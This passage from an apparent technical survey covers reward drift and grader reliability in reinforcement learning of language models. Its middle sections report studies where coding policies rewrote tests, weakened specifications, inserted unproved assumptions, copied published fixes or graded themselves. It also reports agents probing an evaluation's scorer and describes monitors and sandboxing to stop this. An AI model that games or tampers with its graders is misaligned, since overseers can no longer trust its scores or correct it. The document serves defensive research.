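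Using fewer responses per problem also delays collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that majority voting collapsed sooner with 16 or more responses per problem. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, so training reinforces that answer more consistently, even when it is wrong. Some rewards based on the policy's confidence also collapsed sooner with more responses. Another confidence-based reward, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's word probabilities are from being equal. It stayed stable with any number of responses but barely improved the policy.

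Researchers have not found a reliable fix. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that removing the shared preference prevented collapse in one set-up, but that the network's instability then moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered.

However, wrong votes do not always ruin a run. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that errors in a batch accumulate when they all push the policy in the same direction, but largely cancel when their directions are unrelated, leaving an update similar to one from a real verifier. The paper says it is still unsettled when training without labels works, and notes that gains can also come from contamination or uninformative rewards. A claim that majority voting taught a model something therefore needs the same random-reward control as a claim about a verifier.

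### Does any fixed reward last?

*The Verification Horizon* gives a general argument for updating the grader. People can't state everything they want in advance, and often notice an omission only when they see a response that exploits it. Every grader therefore only approximates what they want. A stronger policy can find more of the grader's errors, so the Qwen team concludes that the grader has to improve along with the policy.

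The evidence supports this claim for learned graders. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model failed completely, most of the frozen judges in Liu and colleagues' study eventually failed, and fixed rubrics made role-play slightly worse. The evidence is weaker where a rule captures most of the goal. In the *Cooper* experiments, accuracy kept improving under the rule-based Math-Verify and ended within about half a point of the accuracy reached with the updated grader. These runs were short compared with those that produce leading models, so they cannot show that the rule would keep working indefinitely, but they gave no sign that it was becoming less effective.

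Similarly, when Dash and colleagues used exact rules as the reward, the policy reached 88.9% on IFEval after 500 steps, higher than with any learned grader. This shows that a fixed reward can keep working when it matches the stated criterion. However, IFEval applies the same kinds of rule, so the score doesn't measure whether the responses were otherwise useful.

The Qwen team has not tested its general claim directly, and it lists regular updates to the evaluator as future work. Its behaviour monitor, which gains new rules during training, did much better than no monitor. However, the experiment did not include a third run with a monitor whose rules stayed the same, so it cannot show whether adding rules helped. Another of the team's successes suggests that better fixed graders can also work. Its interactive judge for web pages removed an incentive to write ever longer code, although the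 judge was not updated during training.

*The Verification Horizon* also warns that a fixed reward can stop being informative when the policy becomes too good, as when every response in a GRPO group passes. But the usual solution is to find harder problems, which doesn't require changing the verifier.

A fixed grader probably works until the policy learns to produce poor responses that score highly. This may take a few dozen steps when an AI judge grades role-play, but it may not happen within a run when the grader matches numerical answers.

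Critics of updating reply that each new grader brings its own errors, and the results support this too. Two methods with changing criteria did no better than fixed rubrics, untested updates made EvoRS worse, and self-grading made a policy worse than no training. The successes seem to differ from the failures mainly in where the new information comes from. Wolf and colleagues had fresh labels from the gold model, Hong and colleagues had Math-Verify, and Li and colleagues had a separate agent and judge. A policy that grades itself without other labels only feeds its existing judgments back into training.

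The critics also object that updating the reward makes it impossible to read progress from the training curve. In the *Cooper* runs, for example, the policy with a reward near 0.5 was far better than the one with a reward near 1. But a team can still compare policies by testing them on the same benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues did, or by re-scoring old responses with each version of the grader. The objection is therefore a reason to keep the evaluation unchanged even when the training reward is updated.

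### Fixed stages and numbered versions

A compromise is to keep the whole grader fixed during each stage, so that scores within a stage are comparable, and to switch to a new numbered version only between stages. A held-out grader that never supplies rewards scores every checkpoint on the same prompts throughout the project.

A stage can end on a schedule, or when the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls. The team then samples responses from the current policy and gets labels from people or from a verifier that the policy does not influence. It fits a candidate grader to the new labels and the old ones, which are included to guard against forgetting. The current grader and the candidate then both score a set of old and recent labelled responses that neither was fitted to.

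Suppose the current grader agrees with 92% of the old labels and 70% of the new ones, and the candidate agrees with 91% and 85%. The candidate is much better on the new labels and only slightly worse on the old ones, so the team would probably adopt it. If the candidate agreed with only 75% of the old labels, it would have lost too much accuracy on them, and the team should keep the current grader and refit. If the policy has already learned to exploit the current grader, the next stage should begin from an earlier checkpoint, as Wolf and colleagues' failed recoveries suggest.

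The best length for a stage is an open question. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps between updates, while Li and colleagues trained for five. Li and colleagues chose a regular interval to keep the method simple and control cost, and they suggest that future systems could update when enough evidence of failure has built up. Short stages give the policy less time to exploit any one version of the reward, but each stage supplies fewer new examples, and people can't label thousands of responses every few minutes.

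The held-out grader also needs some protection. The policy never trains on its scores, but the team uses them to choose checkpoints and to decide when a stage should end. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints is a mild form of best-of-n selection, so the chosen checkpoint's score will tend to be slightly too high. This selection pressure is tiny compared with the pressure from training on millions of graded responses, but it builds up over many stages. A team can limit it by setting aside some prompts and a different evaluator, such as human reviewers, until all these decisions are final.

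## When the model can change or bypass its grader

A chat assistant's response reaches the grader as text and can't change the grader. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code on a computer that may also contain the tests that decide its reward.

A verifier is fixed only if the policy can't affect anything the verifier reads. Suppose the tests for the median program now include the list 1, 2, 3, 10 with the expected answer 2.5, and an agent changes that answer to 3. The verifier's code hasn't changed, but it now passes the faulty halfway-position program and fails a correct one. If the system restores the test file after each attempt, the verifier accepts one error. If the altered file remains, the verifier also uses it to grade later attempts, so the policy has caused reward drift.

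An agent can earn a reward without doing the intended work in three main ways:

- It can change the grader, for example by weakening a test that its program fails.
- It can change the question, for example by narrowing "find the median of any list" to lists of odd length. The grader then correctly reports that the program meets the easier requirement.
- It can obtain the answer, for example by finding a published solution and submitting it.

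A copied solution may be good, and someone who wants a bug fixed may be glad that the assistant found an existing fix. But rewarding it in training reinforces searching instead of debugging, and searching won't help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an extreme form of self-grading, in which the policy grades its own response from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. The policy then earns more by giving itself a 1 than by grading honestly, unless its work is perfect.

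### Models that rewrite their own tests

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models that edit their own reward, using environments built to make this possible. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a coding policy with access to its test function learned during reinforcement learning to replace the checks with statements that always pass. The paper proposes a remedy that acts on the model's internal representations, but acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

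*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) makes this kind of cheating easy to measure. The policy must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. It receives the problem and the test in separate files and can rewrite both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes with the files as the policy left them. A separate check, which isn't used in training, compares the answer with the original problem.

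Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the training with models that had first learned from about 15,600 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but in about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had passed by cheating, so filtering by test result couldn't remove them.

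After being given those few examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak of training. Their training reward rose as their real solutions disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated when given the same examples, so some models are much more susceptible than others.

The two models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, which is plausible, but the models also differ in size. A team that protected only the test file would have stopped almost all of the larger model's cheating and none of the smaller model's.

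Learning to cheat may also affect a model's other behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), measures of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend) rose clearly around the time a policy began to hack its reward, but did not rise in policies that never learned to hack. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed close to the level of the policies that never hacked. Training a model beforehand on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour made it express that belief, but did not give the same protection.

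### How often coding agents take shortcuts

These experiments left the tests open on purpose. *The Verification Horizon* gives figures for a training environment that the Qwen team had already tried to secure. The team had removed later changes from each project's history, since these might reveal the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer then looked for seven suspicious behaviours in a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts to repair software. The overall pass rate was 60.0%.

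| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the repair to how grading might work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up outside information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
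| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviours that sought the answer outside the project were associated with above-average pass rates. The Qwen team concludes that securing the environment had reduced the benefit of the other shortcuts. That may be true, but agents may also tamper when they are stuck on a hard task, so their pass rate would be low even if tampering helped. Comparing attempts at the same task with and without tampering would distinguish between these explanations.

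The labels are also broad. One example listed under changing the tests is an agent that created a new test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers routinely do. The team worried that such a file could affect the grading if it stayed in place. The figures therefore measure how often agents did something that could compromise the result, and deliberate cheating was probably rarer.

Retrieving a solution was rare and accounted for only about 5% of all passes. But attempts that did it passed about 13 percentage points more often than those that didn't, so training is likely to make it more common, and it can become a large problem later in the run.

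### What the monitor changed

To prevent this, the Qwen team added a monitor to training. It records each attempt's commands, network use, file edits and final repair, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty lowers its reward. After each training interval, an AI reviewer examines recent attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

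The team compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three sets of software repair tasks. A pass counts as flagged if the attempt triggered the monitor and as clean if it didn't. In each table cell, the first figure is for the policy trained without the monitor and the second is for the policy trained with it. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
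|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitor almost eliminated flagged passes, and clean passes rose by about 20 points. Total passes fell by almost 8 points, so a team that looked only at the tests would have preferred the policy trained without the monitor. While that policy was training, its test pass rate stayed high, but its clean pass rate dropped sharply towards the end.

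The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same monitor supplied the penalty and defined "clean". A policy that switched to a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would appear to have stopped cheating. The monitor can also flag honest work, such as when an agent looks up a fix but solves the problem its own way. If half of the flagged passes were honest, the average rate of honest passes would be 54.5% without the monitor and 60.8% with it, a gain of 6 points instead of 20. To find the real figure, people would have to review a sample of attempts from both policies without relying on the monitor's list.

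The penalised reward was also not fixed. Each task's tests stayed the same, but the list of patterns grew, so the same attempt could earn full reward in one interval and a penalty in the next. Because of this deliberate reward drift, a team comparing checkpoints should check saved records of each checkpoint's attempts against the final list.

### Checking that the question is unchanged

None of the seven behaviours involves changing the question, perhaps because a bug report contains nothing formal to change. Changing the question is a more serious problem in formal verification, where a program called a verifier proves that code meets a precise specification for every possible input. Unlike a set of tests, a proof can't miss even-length lists if the specification covers them. But if a policy weakens the specification from "the output is the median" to "the output is a number", even a useless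 program may have a valid proof.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained agents to write programs and proofs together. They gave each agent a specification that it had to return unchanged, and ran two checks on every submission:

1. The system extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares its content with the original. Changes in layout are fine, but the submission fails if any requirement is missing, weaker or limited to easier inputs.
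2. The system searches for instructions that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. It allows those that the task's author wrote and rejects any that the agent added.

The checks take priority over the verifier's verdict, and the scores rank every kind of cheating below honest work.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
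| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| An assumption in place of a proof | −2 or lower |

A partial proof earns credit for the share of required claims that the verifier can prove. The system counts the required claims in the original task before the agent starts, so the agent can't raise its share by adding trivial claims.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the checks, depending on the model. In the runs on DafnyBench, a collection of short verified programs, this rate fell at every model size, and almost to zero for the largest model (35 billion parameters). On SWE-Proof, where the specifications describe changes to real Python projects, the rate ended at 0.4% for the task of writing both code and proof.

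The high initial rates show that models often altered the specification before this reward had affected their behavior, perhaps through careless copying. Without the checks, training would have reinforced any alteration that made a proof easier. None of the comparison runs removed the checks, so it is unclear how much more common these alterations would have become.

On new DafnyBench tasks, the largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, and on new SWE-Proof tasks it rose from 56.3% to 100%. Success required both a complete proof and an intact specification. The final rates are probably slightly high, because Ma, Zhang and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on the same tasks. Most of the improvement on DafnyBench seems to come from partial credit, since a pass-or-fail reward with the same checks reached only 71.0%.

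Comparing specifications is the stronger of the two checks, because the system has the exact original to compare against. The search for unproved assumptions relies on a list of forbidden instructions, so it can miss any that were left off the list. In one logged attempt, the task was impossible because its specification contradicted itself. The agent recognized this and inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved. The search caught the assumption, and the agent then considered whether one worded differently would pass.

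### Grading a separate copy

A simpler defence is to keep the grader where the agent can't reach it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did this in another experiment, where the agent had to repair a real software project as well as write a proof. The agent had no network access and worked on a copy of the project without its later history or the tests for the repair. The system collected the agent's changes and discarded any that affected test files, test settings or the way Python starts up. It then applied the rest to a fresh copy elsewhere and ran the hidden tests there.

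In a run where a separate, frozen model helped with the proofs, the share of new problems whose repair passed the hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training. Without this helper, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, a trend too weak to distinguish from chance. The hidden tests are better evidence than the proofs because the proofs cover a small program that models the required behaviour, not the repair itself. In the last evaluation of the run with the helper, 87.2% of attempts had a complete proof, but only 72.5% had a working repair.

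Hiding the grader from the model matters, as does protecting it from changes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

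Separation has limits. Some tasks need internet access, so an agent may still find a published solution, and a monitor remains useful for those tasks. The policy may also remember a public fix from its earlier training, and hidden tests can still accept wrong programs if they cover too few cases. But separation removes the easiest ways to interfere, and it doesn't require the team to predict every trick. The safest general design is to grade a copy of the work in a separate environment, using the original question along with tests and reference answers that the policy can't read or change.

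## Checking that the grader still gives the same scores

Keeping the grader on a separate machine stops the policy from changing it, but its scores can still change for ordinary reasons. An engineer might reword a prompt, a company might replace a model, or a busy server might stop a slow program before it finishes. The only visible effect may be a slightly higher or lower average reward, which is easy to miss.

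### How a grader changes unnoticed

Many AI judges run on another company's servers, and a team calls them by name. If the company puts a new model behind the same name, the same request can get a different score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured what such a replacement might do. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, average scores for the same chatbot responses rose on four of five criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, a team could easily mistake a rise of that size for progress.

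Changing the judge's prompt can have a much larger effect. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 study, compared three versions of a judge on the same eight stored responses. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The first version failed all eight responses on format, and the later versions failed none. Eight responses are too few to show how common such jumps are, but the study's advice never to pool scores from different judge versions is sensible.

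A verifier also needs a parser, which finds the answer in a response or reads the results of a test run. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that a change in how a program matched tests between runs altered 1,051 recorded verdicts, and declares the paper's earlier analyses of those test outcomes void.

Library updates can also change the scores. Suppose the median verifier from the first section compares printed text, and a newer library prints 2.50 where the old one printed 2.5. Correct programs then start to fail, even though nobody has changed the verifier's own code.

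Heavy load causes intermittent drift in a grader's scores. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from training a coding model. Disks on the machines that ran the agents' code were about 95% full at peak times, and the constant clean-up slowed everything down. Timeouts ruined 6% to 7% of attempts. A separate bug made some verifiers read the wrong system settings, which corrupted the verdicts on another 6% to 7% of samples.

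The developers first blamed the learning algorithm for slow progress and crashes, and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the machines. After repairs, the error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed.

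Finally, some tests, which programmers call *flaky*, pass on one run and fail on the next with identical code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists common causes: outside services, checks that depend on the time, random data, and parts of a program that run at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order.

### Machine faults recorded as wrong answers

The harm these faults do depends on how the system records them. Suppose all 16 responses in a GRPO group are correct, but one gets 0 because its machine stopped responding. That response has an advantage of −3.87 and the others have +0.26, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

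*Code-A1* (2026) retries a failed execution up to five times and then gives the response a reward of zero. The paper argues that this causes no wrong update because responses in the same group share the same reward, which is true only if the whole group fails. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports set-up failures as failures instead of as zero rewards, and *Train What You Deploy* (2026) tests each environment before the agent starts and discards the attempt if the test fails.

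Timeouts are harder to classify, because the cause may be slow code or a busy machine. Discarding every timeout would remove the penalty for writing slow code. A team can rerun the program on an idle machine and keep the score of zero only if the program times out again.

### Recording and pinning the parts

The quickest check is to see whether the grader's files have changed. A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly gives a different hash. A team can store hashes of the grader's code, tests, reference answers, prompts, settings and model weights at the start of a run and compare them with new hashes at every checkpoint. If a hash differs, the file has changed, but the scores may still be the same.

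*Pinning* prevents some changes by making the system load one exact version of each library and model instead of the latest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) pinned open models to exact revisions of the weights. They also hashed their prompts, settings and analysis code before each stage of the study.

For a hosted judge, the nearest equivalent is a dated version of the model. Zhang and Yang warn that a provider can still change how it runs a dated version without telling anyone. A team that wants to be certain of the weights has to run an open model itself. Neither hashes nor pinned versions account for changes in server load or in a website that a test visits.

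### Replaying stored responses

In a replay, the team tests the scores directly by keeping a sample of responses with their original scores, rescoring them with the current grader, and comparing each response's old and new scores. Comparing only the averages, as in the earlier two-by-two example, could miss a change that raises half the scores and lowers the other half.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 stored evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and selects new versions by their test results. Each evaluation was of a repair that one agent version had written for one software task. They ran the tests on each repair three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. The 11,574 runs took about 69 hours of machine time, or 21 seconds each.

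Only two evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts across the normal runs. Another 23, or 1.2%, gave a verdict that differed from the archived one in all six runs:

- Seven followed a revision of the list of tests that a repair must pass.
- Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the replay could not reach because it had no network access.
- Seven, all on one task, had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine.

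Rebuilding the software environments changed the majority verdict in 16 evaluations. These changes did not affect which agent version was best or how three variants of the system ranked. However, the best version led by 13 tasks out of 200, so a few wrong verdicts could not have changed that result. They could more easily change the result of a closer comparison.

These rates are much lower than those in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, where thousands of attempts competed for the same disks. Ding and colleagues limited the processors but saw no timeouts. A replay on lightly loaded machines can therefore miss faults that appear only under load, so a team should run at least some replays through the training servers at busy times.

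The replay must also give the grader exactly what it received the first time. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes an agent's changes to test files before grading, so replaying the complete repairs would have tested different code. Ding and colleagues discovered this before the main experiment by comparing file sizes and checksums.

### Choosing what to replay

A second experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how a replay can look more reassuring than it is. They regraded repairs that the SWE-bench Pro benchmark had accepted, using its offline option, which cuts off the network. All 281 usable repairs passed. But the option affects grading only for projects in the Go language, which may download libraries during grading, and just 59 of the repairs were for Go projects. The other 222 went through the same grader as before, so they couldn't reveal a problem with the option.

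If n independent responses all keep their verdicts, the 95% upper limit p on the share that the change affects satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With n = 59 repairs that the change could affect, the upper limit p is 4.95%. Wrongly counting all 281 repairs would give 1.1%. To bring the limit below 3%, the replay would have to include at least 99 repairs that the change could affect.

The sample should also include varied solutions, because a reference solution may pass where other correct ones fail. In an earlier stage, Ding and colleagues tested a grader with a stored set of libraries chosen to fit the reference solution. The reference passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted repairs failed because they needed different library versions. The researchers had picked these tasks to look for this problem, so 6 in 15 does not estimate how common it is. The sample should include stored failures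 too, because a change might make the grader too lenient.

### Learning the normal noise

Some scores change between runs even when the grader stays the same. A team can measure how many by running the replay twice with nothing changed. If 4 of 1,000 verdicts normally differ between two runs, 6 differences after a library update are probably ordinary variation, but 60 are strong evidence that the update affected grading.

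Scores based on running time can be very noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for speed by ranking them against a fixed list of human solutions. When they timed programs on the same machines that did the training, rerunning unchanged code moved its rank by 41 percentage points on average. A policy trained on those timings would have been rewarded largely according to how busy the machines were.

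After the timing moved to dedicated machines, short-term variation was small, but the whole service still became faster or slower over time. Correcting for this drift with a shift and a scaling raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

A test can give the same result on every rerun and still be flaky. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that earlier research had found to be flaky. After 100 runs on new hardware, only 49 (36%) had both passed and failed. Adding a second method, which puts the machine under stress, raised the share to 45%.

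Finding rare failures takes many runs. A test that fails once in 100 runs will pass three times in a row 97% of the time, and the team would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *SWE-Milestone* uses three runs to screen out flaky tests, which catches mainly those that fail often. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites a study that ran each project's tests 10,000 times. A safeguard that takes less compute is to log each test's result separately during training and look for tests that sometimes fail on identical code.

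### What three judge updates changed

An anchor set takes more work than a replay, because people have to label it, but it also shows which version of a grader is closer to human judgement.

Zhang and Yang used anchors to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They collected 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had identified the proposals' flaws. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed a pool to check whether the anchors were representative. The researchers then scored the proposals with the old and new versions of three open models.

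| Update | Average score in the pool | Gap between clean and flawed anchors | Rank agreement of old and new | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

The averages and gaps are in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges put all proposals in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column gives the share of the old judge's top 30% that the new judge replaced.

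Newer judges were not generally stricter. The newer Qwen and Mistral judges were more lenient than the older ones, and Gemma's shift in the pool was too small to distinguish from zero. Giving the old and new judges the same facts about each proposal reduced the difference only slightly, so what the models knew was not the main cause.

The average also hides the most important differences. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

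s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each quality, b for a constant, and g for the step that turns the total into a score. An update can change each part separately.

A change in b moves the *origin* of the scale, which shifts every score by the same amount. Scores of 4, 5 and 7 might become 5, 6 and 8. The order stays the same, and adding 1 to the old scores makes them comparable with the new ones. Zhang and Yang put Qwen mainly in this class.

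A change in w alters the *order*. Two proposals that both scored 5 might now score 4 and 7, and no rule that uses only the old score can produce both numbers. For example, the new version of Gemma was harsher by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. These opposite shifts largely cancelled in the average.

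If g becomes flat, the judge loses *resolution*, because different proposals get the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the pool. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and it listed more defects for flawed anchors than for clean ones. Only the step from comments to score had failed, so a team that read a few of the comments would have seen nothing wrong.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored Mistral's range of scores. On a set of code-review tasks, the same model's scores did not collapse. The failure was specific to this combination of model, prompt and task, so a team has to run the check with its own prompt on its own kind of response.

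Some of the changes in the table are noise. When each Qwen version scored the pool a second time, 24% to 29% of its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that the update added 12 percentage points to this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The last two estimates do not match the table, since they imply a total change of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. Ties may explain part of the mismatch. Under Mistral 3.2, 86% of pairs had equal scores, so the tie-breaking rule largely determined the top 30%.

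### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang base an audit on these classes that takes about 200 calls to the judges on labelled anchors. The audit consists of three yes-or-no questions, answered in order, and the first yes determines what to do.

| Question | Sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
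| Has the order changed? | Old and new agree less than either version agrees with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate the old scores |

The order matters because calibration can't repair the first two problems. On Gemma, a straight-line calibration fitted to the anchors increased the average error from 1.01 to 1.20 points. On Qwen, it reduced the error slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81. So even on Qwen, calibration corrected the average score much better than the scores of individual proposals.

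Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from the three updates, but tested them on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash. Both new judges clearly separated the clean anchors from the flawed ones, and the audit's recommendation for both was calibration. For the GPT pair, the researchers also scored 220 proposals from the pool. The old and new judges' decisions differed on 33% of these proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the difference on the proposals to 19%.

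The recommendation to calibrate does not follow from the audit's second question. For both the GPT pair and Qwen, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, so applying the audit literally would have meant rescoring in both cases. Rescoring is the safer choice when a team has the resources, and for a few thousand stored responses it usually does.

In GRPO training, a shift that adds the same amount to every score cancels out if one judge version scores the whole group, but a change in how the judge ranks responses affects the updates directly. If the judge loses resolution and gives most responses the same score, most of the signal disappears. For example, if each response independently had a 93% chance of getting the usual score, 31% of groups of 16 would have identical scores and provide nothing to learn from. In most of the other groups, one or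 two responses with unusual scores would dominate the update.

### An alarm that can run at every step

The audit suits an update that the team knows about. To catch an unannounced one, a team could re-score anchors continually, but running an ordinary significance test each time would make a false alarm increasingly likely, because a 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately. In Li's simulations, a z-test repeated at every new anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

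Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For each anchor, it compares the judge's score y with the human label h, both between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

A value of 0.5 means that they agree. The baseline q is the average of g over all anchors under the original judge. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and, to detect a harsher judge, multiplies it after each anchor by

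1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the test sets before seeing the new score. A second bet uses g − q instead, to detect a more lenient judge.

If the judge has not changed, g averages q, so each factor averages 1 and no way of choosing λ can increase the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches M is then at most 1/M, no matter how often anyone checks. With R criteria and two directions for each, an alarm threshold of 2R/α keeps the overall probability of a false alarm to at most α.

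With one criterion and α = 0.05, the threshold is 40. The baseline is 0.5 and the bet is 1. If a harsher judge's scores are 0.2 lower on average, g averages 0.4. The wealth then grows by a factor of about 1.1 per anchor and passes 40 after about 39 anchors. Variation in g slows this growth. If g alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, the growth factors alternate between 1.3 and 0.9, and the alarm goes off after about 47 anchors.

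A bet of 2 would reach the threshold in 21 anchors if g were always 0.4. But a single anchor with g = 1 would reduce the wealth to zero, and it would stay there. Li's method therefore adjusts the bet according to the earlier anchors.

Li designed the test for companies that monitor a finished product with an AI judge. When the product's scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. The anchors never change, so only the judge can move their scores. A second betting test watches for a fall in the product's own scores, and the two together give a verdict:

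- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the product test, or within a set number of items after it, the judge has changed.
- If only the product test raises an alarm, or the anchors follow too late, the product has changed.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot responses, with α = 0.1, and switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash at item 300. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth item, the test raised an alarm in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the switch. Two of these alarms probably came before the switch, because Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97% and seems to exclude such early alarms. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the test detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs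 on each dataset.

When the judge becomes harsher, it is harder to tell whether the judge or the product has changed, because the product's scores fall too. Li tested this by giving the original judge a stricter prompt. When the anchors had up to 50 items to catch up with the product test, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs. Allowing 300 items reduced these errors to 10.

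### Using the alarm during training

The anchor half of Li's method applies directly to training, but the product half doesn't, because it assumes that average scores should stay level and training is meant to change them. As long as the policy can't access the grader, a team needs only the anchor alarm to know that the grader has changed.

The test is also faster during training. DeepSeek graded 512 responses per step, so adding 16 anchors per step would increase grading by about 3%. At that rate, the alarm in the example above would come in the third step. The anchors should go through the same servers, prompts and parser as ordinary responses, or the test will miss faults in those parts. They should never serve as training examples.

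An alarm comes some time after the change. The stored anchor scores show roughly when the shift began, so the team can return to a checkpoint from before it. Replaying with the older version of each part then helps find the cause.

If a verifier should always give the same result, one verdict that differs from the stored one, and still differs on a rerun, is enough to show drift, so a betting-based test is unnecessary.

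Li's test measures only the average gap for each criterion, so it can miss a judge that becomes harsher on weak responses and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did. Such a shift may barely change the average. Applying Zhang and Yang's three questions to the anchors at each checkpoint would cover this case, and about 24 anchors with a fixed mix of clean and flawed items are usually enough for a judge that still works. Counting identical scores is the best way to catch a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

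Old anchors can show that a grader has changed, but not that it is wrong about new kinds of response. The flawed median verifier, for instance, would pass every replay. Finding such errors requires people to label the policy's current responses.

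## Checking that a high score still means good work

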